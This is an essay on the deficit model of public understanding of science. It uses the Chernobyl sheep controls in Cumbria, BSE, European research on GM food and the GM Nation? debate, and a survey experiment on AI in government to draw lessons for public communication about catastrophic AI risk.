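# Public engagement on catastrophic AI risk and the lessons of GM food, nuclear waste and climate change

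## What is the deficit model, and why does it matter for catastrophic AI risk?

The deficit model is the assumption that people distrust a technology, or are indifferent to a danger, because they lack knowledge, and that giving them the facts will change their minds. Social scientists in Britain coined the name in the late 1980s to criticize officials and scientists who met opposition to nuclear power, for example, and concluded that the opponents needed a better explanation. Even if people object to a technology because they lack knowledge, they may keep objecting after they learn the facts.

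The same reasoning appears in arguments about catastrophic AI risk, the possibility that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control, or extinction. People who think the danger is small may blame public worry on films and ignorance of how the systems work, while people who think it is large may blame public calm on the same ignorance. Both groups will then want to explain more to the public. But specialists disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is, so it is not obvious which facts the public is missing.

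### Where the idea came from

Critics usually trace the model to the Royal Society's *The Public Understanding of Science* (1985), which a group led by the geneticist Walter Bodmer wrote for Britain's national academy of science. Bodmer's group argued that wider understanding of science would make the country more prosperous and improve public and private decisions. It told scientists they had a duty to communicate with the public. Jane Gregory notes that the report led to a Committee on the Public Understanding of Science, which set up a book prize and a grants scheme.

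Whether the group held the deficit model is less clear than its reputation suggests. It expected better understanding to lead to better decisions, but "not because the 'right' decisions would then be made", and it said that wider understanding would not automatically bring consensus. It came close to the deficit model on risk. Some people demand absolute safety from drugs and nuclear power stations while accepting much greater risks on the road. The group allowed that beliefs about large organisations and individual freedom might contribute to this, but it attributed a "major contribution" to ignorance of comparative risks and a mistaken idea of what science can deliver. It also observed that people who know more about science give more support to basic research, and inferred that basic research should be explained better. That step from a correlation to a remedy is a small example of the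 deficit model. Yet the group also asked for research into whether people use their scientific understanding at all when they form views on policy, so it considered the question open.

In *Digging for the roots of the deficit model* (2017), Brigitte Nerlich traced the name to a draft paper that the sociologist of science Brian Wynne wrote for a workshop in Lancaster in May 1988. In the same year, Wynne and Robin Millar described the view they opposed, which was that if the public understood science properly, people would think better of what scientists say and do and would support more generous funding. They mentioned the Royal Society's report but illustrated this view with a quotation from an unrelated book on the risks of power production. By 1991 the physicist John Ziman, who had been a member of Bodmer's group, was writing that "a simple deficit model" could not account for what researchers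 had found.

Nerlich found no explicit or implicit endorsement of the deficit model in the 1985 report, and asked what evidence there had ever been that scientists believed it. That reading is too generous to the report, given its passages on risk. But the complaint has some force, because the model began as critics' description of their opponents, and hardly anyone has professed it under that name. It is safer to treat the model as a habit of reasoning that a particular official may or may not show than as a doctrine. Nerlich also warns that scholars attacking the model pushed aside the ordinary job of giving people access to facts.

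### The Cumbrian sheep farmers

Wynne's own evidence came from hill farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England. After the explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986, a radioactive cloud crossed Europe, and in early May thunderstorms washed caesium from it onto the British uplands. Anne Nisbet (2026) describes what followed in *The co-expertise experience of upland sheep farmers in the UK*. The government at first assured people that there was no risk to health. On 13 May the Ministry of Agriculture found 1,500 becquerels per kilogram in lamb from the Cumbrian fells, the high open grazing land, when the limit was 1,000. (A becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.) On 20 June the ministry banned the movement and slaughter of sheep in parts of Cumbria and North Wales for three weeks.

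The three-week figure was based on how quickly lambs excrete caesium. The concentration in their meat halves about every twelve days, so three weeks is enough to bring a lamb at 3,300 becquerels down to the limit, provided that it eats no more caesium. Officials expected the soil to bind the caesium before new grass could absorb it, as researchers had observed in lowland clay. But the fells are acid peat, in which caesium stays mobile, so the grass kept absorbing it and the lambs kept eating it. On 24 July the government made the ban indefinite.

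The farmers could not have corrected the scientists' soil chemistry, but they knew sheep farming, and the scientists' mistakes about it were obvious to them. *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (Wynne, 1992) describes several, drawing on long interviews with the farmers. Officials advised them to keep lambs on the cleaner valley pasture until contamination levels fell, but valley grass is the scarcest thing on a hill farm, and a full flock would have made it "a desert in days". Farmers who took the advice and waited missed the period for compensation. Scientists also spread bentonite, a mineral that binds caesium, on test plots and fenced sheep in to graze them. The farmers warned that fell sheep are used to roaming and would lose condition in a pen, which would ruin the experiment. The scientists ignored the warning and later dropped the trial for that reason.

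These mistakes might have passed as ordinary errors if officials had not been so sure of themselves. They said first that there would be no effects, then that the effects would last three weeks, and they did not admit they had been wrong. So when they announced just as confidently that the caesium came from Chernobyl and had nothing to do with Sellafield, the nuclear complex on the coast below the fells, many farmers did not believe them. The scientists had a decent argument, because the ratio of two caesium isotopes was about two to one in fresh Chernobyl fallout and about ten to one in older Sellafield material. But they overstated this too, and later conceded that only about half the caesium was from Chernobyl. The rest came from sources including weapons tests and a 1957 reactor fire at the Sellafield site.

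When Wynne's team asked farmers why they doubted the isotope evidence, many talked about the 1957 fire and the secrecy around it. The interviewers first thought the farmers were failing to answer the question, then realized they were judging a technical claim by the record of the institutions making it. Some farmers thought the scientists had known all along how long the contamination would last, while others thought the scientists didn't know and were too arrogant to admit it. A representative of the farmers' union told the researchers, "When a scientist says he doesn't know, perhaps there's hope for the future!" The two accusations contradict each other, and a leaflet on caesium chemistry would not have addressed either one.

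From the interviews Wynne drew up seven criteria by which lay people judge experts:

1. Do their predictions come true?
2. Do their claims take account of what other people know?
3. Do their methods, such as field trials, do so too?
4. Do they express themselves, above all in their degree of certainty, in a form that the listener recognises?
5. Are they open to criticism?
6. Who are they tied to, and what is the record of those institutions?
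7. What else has the listener been through that experts treat as a separate matter, as the scientists treated the 1957 fire?

Applying these takes no physics. It takes memory, mostly.

The last restrictions, originally expected to last three weeks, ended on 1 June 2012, after twenty-six years. According to the Food Standards Agency's *Post-Chernobyl monitoring and controls survey reports*, the controls at their widest covered about 9,800 holdings and more than four million sheep. The Independent reported that 334 farms in North Wales and eight in Cumbria were still restricted at the end. By then, the estimated radiation dose to people who ate a lot of the lamb was, on average, well under a tenth of the level at which authorities usually start to worry. The farmers had lost trust over the timetable, bad advice that cost them money, and the silence about mistakes. Their distrust never depended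 on the meat making anyone ill.

Some trust returned locally. Nisbet describes how farmers helped the monitoring teams take measurements and discussed the results with them, and how scientists from a nearby research institute gained a reputation for speaking plainly because they lived in the area and were open about what they did not know. Distrust of central government persisted throughout.

The lesson carries over to AI only partly. Wynne interviewed people in one district with a secretive nuclear plant next door, so the study cannot show how much damage the overconfidence would have done on its own. The farmers were also unusual among lay people because they had real expertise in part of the problem. Collins and Evans reexamined the case in *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, using a theory that distinguishes kinds of expertise and sometimes supports more public involvement in technical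 decisions, sometimes less. Most citizens don't have knowledge of AI training comparable to the farmers' knowledge of fell grazing, but they can still judge a track record, as the farmers did.

### From understanding to dialogue

By the end of the 1990s, bovine spongiform encephalopathy, or mad cow disease, had embarrassed British officials more than the sheep had. They had assured the public during the epidemic that beef was safe, but the disease turned out to kill people. In 2000 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of parliament, published *Science and Society*, with Wynne as one of its two specialist advisers. Lord Jenkin, who had chaired the inquiry, said in a House of Lords (2001) debate that the committee had found a public appetite for science alongside "a crisis of trust", and wanted one-way "public understanding of science" to give way to "a new mood of dialogue".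 The committee argued that people who seem hostile to science are often objecting to how officials have treated a question that also involves values as purely scientific and ruled out other concerns.

John Durant, the other adviser, later said the report captured and sped up an existing trend, according to Wonkhe's *Sage shows that public trust in science is as live a question*. The committee wanted institutions to go beyond polls and focus groups and give diverse groups real influence. It also expected dialogue to raise public trust and secure science's "license to practise". These aims are in tension, because an institution that opens a dialogue to gain trust has already decided what the dialogue should produce.

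### Kinds of engagement, and what they are for

Public engagement is any organised contact in which an institution informs citizens, asks their views, or makes decisions with them. Gene Rowe and Lynn Frewer, in *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* (2005), sorted it by which way information flows. In *communication*, information flows from the institution to the public. In *consultation*, the public gives its views at the institution's request, but the two do not discuss them. In *participation*, information flows both ways, and either side may change its mind.

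The sheep controls involved all of these. The June 1986 announcement was communication. The Food Standards Agency's 2010 workshop, where farmers, unions and radiation experts worked through alternatives to the existing monitoring, was participation. In 2011, a twelve-week consultation on ending the controls drew fifteen responses.

Participation sometimes takes the form of deliberation, a structured discussion in which people hear evidence and opposing views before reaching a judgement. Organisers may convene a mini-public to deliberate on a public question. This is a small group of citizens, usually drawn by lot to mirror the population. A citizens' assembly is one kind of mini-public.

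Whichever way information flows, an institution may want to inform people, persuade them, or share a decision with them, and it can easily announce one of these aims while pursuing another. Informing succeeds if people understand the matter, even if they then object to the plan, whereas persuading succeeds only if they come to agree with it. An institution that shares a decision accepts beforehand that it may not get its way. A fair test of any "dialogue" is therefore what its sponsor would do if well-informed people rejected the plan.

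Toomey and Elliott, in *Does science communication have its goals wrong?*, suspect that many sponsors have never asked themselves this. They think that sponsors who talk about listening still believe good enough engagement will bring everyone to the scientists' conclusions. They want science communicators to give up persuasion and equip people to act on their own values. Their diagnosis is convincing, but a rule against persuasion seems too strict. A ministry that finds contaminated lamb has good reason to persuade people not to eat it, as long as it is open about doing so.

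### Terms for the case of AI

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that build the most capable AI systems. Much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the companies themselves. This puts the labs in roughly the same position as the ministry's scientists in 1986, except that the labs also sell the systems.

It is therefore important to distinguish whether people trust an institution from whether it deserves their trust. An advertising campaign can increase trust without making the institution more trustworthy. The survey figures that the Royal Society cited when it returned to Bodmer's subject in 2026 measure only trust. They show that 87% of the British public trusted scientists working for universities, while fewer trusted those in industry and government, and views on AI were sharply divided.

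Salience is how highly people rank an issue among those that matter to them, not whether they worry about it when asked. Surveys can mislead about salience, and in Cumbria they would have misled about belief as well. Many farmers there had relatives or neighbours working at Sellafield and kept their suspicions private, so Wynne thought an efficient attitude survey would have recorded them as "don't know". When they became openly hostile, the change looked sudden even though their suspicions were not new.

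Backlash occurs when communication lowers trust or hardens opposition, including along party lines. Complacency is failing to prepare or act because a danger seems remote, handled or exaggerated. Governments and companies are as capable of complacency as the public.

False public reassurance about severe AI risk encourages complacency while people believe it and invites backlash when it fails. The Cumbrian forecast failed because scientists applied results from clay soils to peat. A lab runs the same risk if it declares a system safe after testing it in conditions unlike those in which people will use it.

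The opposite error is to raise alarm that does no good. People may not believe a warning, perhaps because the speaker profits from the technology or because earlier warnings came to nothing, or they may believe it and do nothing. In psychology, a fear appeal is a message that stresses a threat in order to change attitudes or behaviour, and efficacy is the belief that an action would work and that one can take it. Someone who accepts that AI might kill everyone but sees no useful action to take has a reason to stop listening.

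Trying to avoid alarming people can lead to false reassurance. In Nisbet's account, this happened in 1986, when officials assumed that lay people could not handle uncertainty and risk, and so told the farmers that everything would soon be fine.

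## Does teaching people the facts change their minds?

Bodmer's group expected explanation to win support for basic research. For explanation to win support, better-informed people must be more favourable, which a survey can check, and informing people must make them more favourable, which takes an experiment to test. Researchers have since done many surveys and experiments. Much of the experimental work concerns genetically modified (GM) food, meaning food made from or with organisms whose genes scientists have altered directly.

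### Do people who know more science like it more?

Survey researchers usually measure knowledge with a true-or-false quiz. Two of the false statements are that lasers work by focusing sound waves and that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes while GM tomatoes do. The researchers then ask the same people whether they agree that, for example, modern science does more harm than good.

Evans and Durant (1995), in *The relationship between knowledge and attitudes in the public understanding of science*, compared knowledge with attitudes among more than 2,000 people in Britain. Those who understood more science were slightly more favourable to science in general. Their opinions were also more consistent, and they distinguished more sharply between kinds of research. But they were less supportive of morally contentious work, such as research on human embryos, and Evans and Durant concluded that a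 better-informed public might hold such research back. This is awkward for the deficit model, because institutions often respond to objections by explaining the science, and the people who understood more science objected more to this work.

Allum, Sturgis and colleagues (2008), in *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures*, gathered the raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries from 1989 to 2004. For each survey, they estimated how closely attitudes followed quiz scores after adjusting for age, sex and education. Many surveys covered several technologies, so this produced 499 estimates, which they averaged.

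The average standardised coefficient was 0.08. Someone whose quiz score is one standard deviation above the mean, higher than about five people in six, will typically have an attitude only 0.08 of a standard deviation more favourable than the mean. Knowledge is associated with roughly 0.6% of the variation in attitudes (0.08 squared), and the rest is associated with other factors, including measurement error. If two people are picked at random, the one who knows more will also be the more favourable one 52 or 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if knowledge and attitudes were unrelated.

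The average conceals differences between topics. Adding up the coefficients in the model that Allum and colleagues fitted gives these figures:

| Knowledge tested | Attitude towards | Coefficient | Rough share of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General science | Science in general | 0.14 | 2% |
| General science | GM food | 0.03 | 0.1% |
| General science | Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.1% |
| Biology and genetics | GM food | 0.07 | 0.5% |

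Scores on a general science quiz barely predict what someone thinks of GM food. Biology quiz scores do better, but still explain only half of one per cent of the variation in attitudes. Allum and colleagues reasonably take the improvement as a sign that knowledge matters most when it concerns the thing in question. They also cite research from 1992 in which Martin and Tait found very knowledgeable people both strongly for and strongly against agricultural biotechnology. A correlation cannot register this effect because the two groups cancel out.

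The link is small but hard to explain away. When Allum and colleagues added 200 imaginary results of exactly zero to their data, the average fell only to 0.05. Some of the same researchers later tested the link on a much larger scale in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024). Using a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries, they found a coefficient of 0.158 for attitudes to science in general. People who knew more were more favourable in every country except Morocco. The survey tested knowledge with only three questions, one of which asked whether respondents had ever heard of a vaccine. A crude test tends to hide part of a real relationship, so Sturgis and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound. They may well be right, but even if the true coefficient were twice as large, knowledge would account for only about a tenth of the variation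 in attitudes.

This evidence doesn't show that knowledge causes the attitude, because people who already like science may read more about it, as Sturgis and colleagues acknowledge. A weak correlation also doesn't prove that teaching is useless. A good course might change people's attitudes even if citizens who know more have only slightly different attitudes from those who know less.

### What happened when researchers informed people about GM food

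Scholderer (2004), in *Consumer Attitudes towards Genetically Modified Foods in Europe*, describes an experiment he and Lynn Frewer published in 2003. They gave shoppers realistic information about GM food, then offered them four products, one with a GM label. Some participants read a glossy brochure about gene technology. According to Grunert's *Consumer acceptance of genetically modified food products in Europe*, the brochure gave arguments for and against and described the supporters and opponents and their interests. Others read a short product sheet. The sheet for a beer explained that GM yeast cut the brewing time to about a week, which saved energy, and that no genetic material survived in the finished drink. Another group saw advertisements, including one with the slogan "Discussions won't save energy resources. Biotechnology will." A control group saw only the products.

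None of the material changed people's measured attitudes, but it did make them less likely to choose the GM product. In the control group, 20% preferred that product, compared with the 25% expected if people had picked at random. Among those who received information, 13% to 15% preferred it, with little difference between those who read the even-handed brochure and those who read the slogan.

Scholderer and Frewer's explanation is that the information activated attitudes people already had. Someone with a vague dislike of GM food may not think about it when choosing a beer, but a brochure on gene technology brings it to mind. The GM label alone did not have this effect. The information failed badly as marketing, but if its purpose was to help people choose in line with their own opinions, it may have worked rather well.

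*Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods* (Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl, 2003) found that, among 1,405 consumers in Denmark, Germany, Italy and the United Kingdom, trust in the source of information contributed very little to attitude change. Instead, people seemed to judge the source by whether its message fitted what they already thought of GM food. This complicates the lesson from Cumbria, but the farmers there had dealt for years with the institutions they judged, whereas a shopper reading a leaflet attributed to a European association has little to go on except the message.

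Frewer, Scholderer and colleagues wrote in a July 2000 working paper that their findings probably apply only where people already have well-established attitudes to GM food. Later work also suggests that existing attitudes matter. The American Marketing Association's *Changing the Mind of an Anti-GM Consumer* summarises research in which Nguyen Pham and Naomi Mandel (2019) separated weak opponents from strong ones. A range of favourable messages persuaded the weak opponents, but strong opponents reacted against them. Strong opponents responded just as badly to a message that GM food was safe as to one that it was unsafe, perhaps because the word "safe" mostly reminded them of danger. Telling them about a benefit, such as better nutrition, worked better.

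The result was different when McPhetres and colleagues (2019) taught people the science behind GM food over five weeks. By the end, participants had more favourable attitudes to GM food, were more willing to eat it and thought it less risky. So facts can change minds even on this subject. But five weeks of lessons differ from a brochure in more than the number of facts. Learners have time to ask questions and nobody is trying to sell them anything, so the study doesn't show that the shoppers just needed more facts. A school could copy this approach, but a ministry facing an angry public could not, because the people it most wants to reach would have to enrol.

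### People who think they already know

People who think they already understand a technology may see no reason to learn more about it. Fernbach and colleagues (2019) found that the strongest opponents of GM food scored lowest on questions about science and genetics but rated their own understanding highest. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* reports a weaker version of this pattern. About 21% of the respondents who were completely confident in their knowledge were extremely negative about modifying cattle, compared with 10–14% of the less confident. Hwang and Nam (2020), in *The influence of consumers' knowledge on their responses to genetically modified foods*, found that consumers who overestimated their knowledge saw more risk and less benefit in GM food. These consumers also tended to be better educated and to have come across more negative information.

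Supporters can be overconfident too. In *People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) surveyed British adults about genetics. They found that strong supporters and strong opponents both believed they understood it well, but only the strongest supporters were right.

The fiercest opponents' lack of knowledge fits the deficit model, but it doesn't show that ignorance caused their opposition, because these researchers measured knowledge and opposition without trying to change either. Someone may oppose GM food for another reason, read a lot that agrees with them, and come to feel like an expert. A genetics quiz also tests only some of what a person might know about GM food. Someone who thinks tomatoes have no genes may still know a lot about who owns the seed companies, and may care more about that, in which case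 correcting the mistake about tomatoes would not change their objection.

False claims are still worth correcting. Around 2010, many communicators began to fear a *backfire effect*, in which people who hear a correction believe the false claim more strongly than before. Wood and Porter (2019) tested for it in experiments with more than 10,000 Americans on 52 political topics, many chosen because they divide the parties. On average, people moved towards the facts, and backfire almost never appeared. A government that corrects a false rumour is therefore unlikely to strengthen it.

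Wood and Porter, however, measured whether people accepted the fact. People can accept a fact without changing their opinion of the policy, let alone trusting whoever supplied it. An essay in Boston Review reports that attempts to refute vaccine myths with scientific evidence have mostly been ineffective, and argues that many who hesitate accept that scientists are competent but doubt their motives. A parent can give up a false belief about a vaccine and still distrust the company that makes it. Similarly, people in the GM experiment could accept the facts about yeast and still decline the beer, so the drop in GM choices is compatible with Wood and Porter's result.

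### Does information change opinions about AI?

Opinion about AI was less settled than European opinion about GM food when Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv began their experiment in February 2023. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026) announced the result. Margalit and Raviv recruited American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small paid tasks, and 1,502 of them completed the final survey. At the start, the workers said whether they supported governments using an algorithm instead of an official for decisions such as granting parole, allocating food stamps or placing street lights. Most opposed it, especially for decisions that could punish someone.

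A few days later, either an algorithm or a named member of staff told each worker whether they had got a better-paid or worse-paid job. Both jobs involved the same work. Everyone read eight comments by experts and rated their tone. For some workers the comments were mostly favourable to AI, for others mostly critical, and for the rest about fashion. Four to seven days after that, a seemingly unrelated employer asked the workers again about algorithms in government.

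Workers who had an algorithm as a boss were less satisfied and put in less effort. One complained that an algorithm "doesn't know me personally". Yet the experience made no detectable difference to their views on algorithms in government, whether the algorithm had given them the good job or the bad one. Compared with workers who had read about fashion, those who had read favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely to support using AI to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and those who had read critical comments were 8 points less likely. Favourable comments raised support for AI among sceptics and critical ones lowered it among supporters, so people were not just accepting comments that matched their existing views. The comments had little effect on views about using AI for parole and restraining orders.

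The experiment shows that a lopsided selection of expert opinion can shift people's views for at least several days. The workers read experts' opinions and predictions, and seven of the eight comments in each set leaned the same way. This is closer to persuasion than to teaching, and a company or a campaign group could do it as easily as a university. King's College London overstated the case when it announced that the material was "objective information" and "a major catalyst for changing minds". Margalit and Raviv call the shifts limited and find them mostly in certain areas of policy.

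The result still contrasts with GM food. Margalit and Raviv suggest that people were open to the information partly because AI was not yet a partisan issue, and they think this openness may be temporary. They found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans, and only 15% of their participants were familiar with ChatGPT at the time. If Frewer and colleagues are right that information mostly activates attitudes people already have, the same comments might have less effect today. The experiment does not establish how people respond to warnings of catastrophe, since it dealt with parole and street lighting rather than extinction, but it is evidence against the idea that using AI will by itself teach people what to think about governing it.

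### Which part of the deficit model is wrong

The deficit model is wrong that missing knowledge is the main reason people distrust a technology. If it were, quiz scores would predict attitudes far better than they do, and well-informed Britons would not have been cooler than others towards embryo research. But the model is partly right, because information can change what someone thinks about a specific question if it bears on that question. It is probably more likely to do so before the person has taken a firm position. Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, similarly found from survey data that knowledge clearly matters to attitudes, but in a more complicated way than the deficit model assumes.

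The modest version implies that accurate information can turn people against an institution as well as win their support. Critical comments about AI lowered support among workers who had favoured it, even though those workers had not become less informed. An AI company that is honest about the risks of its systems should therefore be prepared for some people to trust it less, at least about those risks.

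### Why scientists keep believing it

Simis and colleagues (2016), in *The Lure of Rationality*, offer several reasons why the stronger version survives among scientists. Scientific training leads people to expect an audience to weigh evidence as a scientist is supposed to, and few science degrees include training in public communication that would correct this. Scientists who thought less of the social sciences were more likely to hold the deficit model, which makes sense, since social scientists produced most of the evidence against it. Simis and colleagues also found that many scientists regard the public as "an 'other' entity that they are not part of" (quoted in Boston Review), which makes it easier to believe that the public lacks knowledge.

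The model also suits policymakers because it offers a simple explanation of why people object and a remedy that requires little change from institutions. Publishing a leaflet costs less than setting up a new regulator and does not require policymakers to admit a mistake.

Everyday experience probably also encourages experts to attribute disagreement to ignorance. A geneticist who argues in public about GM food will eventually meet the kind of opponent Fernbach and colleagues describe, who is confident but doesn't understand genes. The geneticist is right that the opponent lacks knowledge, and will naturally assume that this explains the disagreement. People who oppose GM food for reasons unrelated to genes make less of an impression, because they give the geneticist nothing to correct.

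The same reasoning now appears in official work on AI. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that most people in its member countries are sceptical about governments using AI, and interprets the many neutral and "don't know" answers as a sign that people lack information or experience. Some of these respondents surely do, but others may be keeping firm suspicions to themselves, as the Cumbrian farmers did. And the workers on Mechanical Turk gained experience of an algorithm without changing their minds about governments using one.

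## Why did reassurance fail on genetically modified food?

In the 1990s, governments and companies told Europeans that approved GM foods were as safe to eat as ordinary ones. Later evidence has supported this claim, but much of the public rejected the foods, partly because people had recently heard an equally confident assurance that beef was safe, which turned out to be wrong.

### From beef to soya

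Mad cow disease (BSE) spread through British cattle in the 1980s because their feed contained the remains of infected animals. Ministers thought it unlikely that people could catch it, and in May 1990 the agriculture minister, John Gummer, offered his four-year-old daughter a burger in front of television cameras to show that beef was safe. On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had developed a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that BSE was the most likely cause. The new disease killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

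Lord Phillips, the judge who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2000 that ministers had not lied. He found that they believed the risk was remote and were so anxious to prevent a panic that they reassured people more firmly than the scientific evidence justified. Officials had treated the Cumbrian farmers in much the same way. Robert May, the government's chief scientific adviser, argued that scientists should instead let "the full messy process" by which they reach an understanding be "spilled out into the open". IIED, a research institute, later quoted his remark.

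The first shipments of GM soya and maize reached Europe from the United States in the same year as Dorrell's announcement. According to *Public Perceptions of Agricultural Biotechnologies in Europe* (Marris, Wynne and colleagues, 2001), GM food had until then seemed to face few obstacles. European law already required regulators to approve each product, and the industry hoped that this would satisfy the public. British shops were selling GM tomato paste and cheese with little controversy, according to the Open University's *The GM Nation? debate*.

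The tomato paste had a label, but the GM soya arrived mixed with conventional beans and went into many processed foods, so people could no longer tell whether they were eating a GM product. Labelling did not guarantee success, though, since retailers later withdrew the paste too.

Monsanto, the American company that had developed the soya, began an advertising campaign in Britain and France in June 1998. The advertisements promised benefits for the environment and the world's food supply, and gave contact details for critics such as Greenpeace. Britain's Advertising Standards Authority upheld several complaints against them, partly because Monsanto had presented its opinions as fact. That autumn the company's pollster, Stanley Greenberg, warned in a memo obtained by Greenpeace that British support for GM food was collapsing. A year later Monsanto's chief executive, Robert Shapiro, conceded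 that people had taken the company's confidence for arrogance.

The polls cannot show that the advertisements caused the collapse in support, though people often tell the story that way. MORI's *GM Food* compares surveys of the British public in which support fell from 31% in December 1996 to 22% in June 1998, while opposition rose from 50% to 58%. MORI carried out the later survey on 6–8 June, when the campaign had barely begun. Two months later, the scientist Arpad Pusztai said on television that GM potatoes had harmed rats, and other scientists disputed his work in public for months. The campaign failed to stop a decline already under way. It may also have made things worse, because people in Marris and colleagues' discussion groups saw the claim that GM crops would "feed the world" as a manipulative marketing ploy.

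The European Union authorised no new GM products after April 1998, and in June 1999 its environment ministers turned the pause into an unofficial moratorium. Large food retailers promised to keep GM ingredients out of their own-brand products. A survey that November found Europeans increasingly opposed to GM food but still in favour of medical uses of biotechnology, as Sakellaris, Torgersen and colleagues report in *Biotechnology and the European public*. The moratorium lasted until 2004, by which time the EU had new rules on labelling and tracing GM ingredients.

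### What officials believed, and what people asked

While the dispute was growing, the European Commission paid for a study of public opinion known as PABE. Between September 1998 and October 1999, Marris and colleagues held 55 focus-group sessions in France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom. They also interviewed officials, companies and campaigners, and asked what these people thought the public believed. They then compared the two and identified ten "myths" about the public, including these:

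| What officials and others believed | What people in the groups said |
|---|---|
| People object because they don't know the science. | They knew little genetics and admitted it, but few of their objections depended on mistakes about genes. |
| People are either for or against GM food. | Most saw good and bad in it, often in the same sentence. |
| People demand zero risk. | They took uncertainty for granted and distrusted institutions that denied it. |
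| People stopped trusting regulators because of BSE. | They thought BSE showed how such institutions normally behave. |
| People want labels so that they can choose what to eat. | They also wanted to send manufacturers a message by boycotting products, and to make harmful ones easier to trace. |

Officials often cited a quiz question about whether ordinary tomatoes contain genes, and told Marris and colleagues that 70% of the population thought ordinary tomatoes had none. In the 1999 survey, 35% gave that answer and another 30% said they didn't know. Anyone who got 70% from those results had counted the "don't know" answers as false beliefs.

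People in the groups wanted to know why anyone needed GM crops, who would benefit, and who had decided to develop them. They asked why nobody had told them before the products were in their food. They also asked whether regulators were strong enough to stand up to large companies, and "who will be responsible in case of unforeseen harm?" A lesson in genetics would have answered none of these questions, and it would not have helped much with their factual doubts. Some pointed out that bees fly from field to field, and many expected that farmers and companies would not follow every rule. Most often they reasoned from how institutions had behaved in the past.

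People saw BSE as typical. A government might have recovered by explaining why GM food was different if they had seen it as an exception, or if they had thought officials had learned from it, but they did not. Marris and colleagues therefore argue that better public relations cannot restore trust. Institutions would have to spend years admitting past mistakes, explaining how they had allowed for uncertainty, and punishing mismanagement, in other fields as well as GM food.

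Marris and colleagues also point out that governments regulated cars heavily before people accepted them, and that some of the early fears, such as pedestrian deaths, came true. They are responding to officials who like to say that people once feared trains and cars and then got used to them. Their point is a fair answer to anyone who expects opposition to a technology to fade on its own.

A focus-group study cannot show how many people hold a view, and its findings depend on which remarks the researchers think matter. Wynne was one of the researchers, and the findings closely match what he had already concluded in Cumbria. But the team had recruited groups they expected to disagree, in countries where the intensity of the dispute varied, and were surprised to hear the same arguments everywhere. Because the arguments were so similar, public concern alone cannot explain why the dispute became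 much fiercer in some countries than in others. Campaigners, newspapers and competition among supermarkets probably contributed a good deal.

### GM Nation?

Britain then tried consulting the public. In 2001 a government advisory body, the Agriculture and Environment Biotechnology Commission, recommended a national debate before ministers decided whether farmers could grow GM crops commercially. The government agreed and promised to listen. It also commissioned separate reviews of the science and the economics.

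*Difficulties in evaluating public engagement initiatives* (Rowe, Horlick-Jones and colleagues, 2005) describes how the debate, called GM Nation?, worked. The organisers first held nine workshops, eight of them with people who were not already involved in the issue, so that ordinary citizens could help set the questions. For six weeks from 3 June 2003, anyone could attend a public meeting. The meetings included six large national events, about 40 hosted by councils and other big organisations, and more than 600 smaller local ones. About 20,000 people took part in all, and members of the public returned more than 36,000 feedback forms.

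The answers on the forms were overwhelmingly hostile to GM. The campaign site GMWatch's *Most Britons 'oppose GM crops'/Read the report* (2003) reprints the official analysis, in which 54% of respondents never wanted GM crops in the United Kingdom and only 8% were happy to eat GM food. But the respondents were volunteers, and people with strong views are more likely to volunteer. So the evaluators commissioned MORI to put the same statements to a representative sample of 1,363 people just after the debate ended.

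| Share who agreed | Feedback forms | Representative sample |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough is known about long-term effects on health | 93% | 85% |
| GM crops could benefit developing countries | 13% | 56% |
| GM crops could benefit consumers (on the form, through cheaper food) | 14% | 45% |

The volunteers and the wider public were almost equally worried about the unknowns, but the public was much more willing to believe that GM crops might have benefits. In the representative sample, 36% opposed GM food, 13% supported it and 39% neither supported nor opposed it. Pidgeon, Poortinga and colleagues (2005), in *Using surveys in public participation processes for risk decision-making*, conclude that British opinion was fragmented, with outright opposition alongside much ambivalence.

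Biotechnology companies had complained that "public meetings do not equal public opinion", and the survey showed they were right. But it also found that only 19% of the sample were confident that the government regulated GM food adequately, and that 79% wanted regulators separate from the government.

Open meetings attract people who already care, and this was enough to produce the bias without a coordinated campaign. The organisers checked 200 forms for signs of one and found that only three people had copied the same text.

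The organisers had foreseen part of this problem, so they recruited 77 people from a range of backgrounds, none of them deeply involved in the issue, into ten "narrow-but-deep" groups. Each group met twice, two weeks apart, and between meetings its members read about GM crops, talked to others and kept diaries. According to the Open University, the recruits were less certain than the volunteers and preferred to delay GM crops rather than ban them. Over the two weeks they became more convinced of the medical benefits, but also more worried about the risks.

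The official report's best-known conclusion from this was that people grow more sceptical of GM food as they understand it better, which Times Higher Education reported under the headline *Better public understanding of GMOs leads to greater scepticism, finds UK study* (2003). That is too strong a conclusion to draw from 77 people. Scott Campbell and Ellen Townsend objected in a letter to Nature that the groups could not show that the volunteers were representative of the country, and the organisers then relied less on the groups for that purpose. The forms are no better as evidence that attitudes hardened, because people who already opposed GM crops may have taken more part in the debate. In McPhetres's five-week course, people became less sceptical.

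Even a perfectly representative debate would have had trouble influencing the decision. The organisers did not settle its objectives until after the first workshop. The debate closed before scientists had published the results of the government's three-year field trials, although a minister told the UK Parliament that there would be a public event in the autumn to discuss them. Holding the debate separately from the scientific and economic reviews was also a mistake. The PABE groups had asked who would benefit and who had checked the risks. These are partly economic and scientific questions, and the public needed the reviewers there to answer them.

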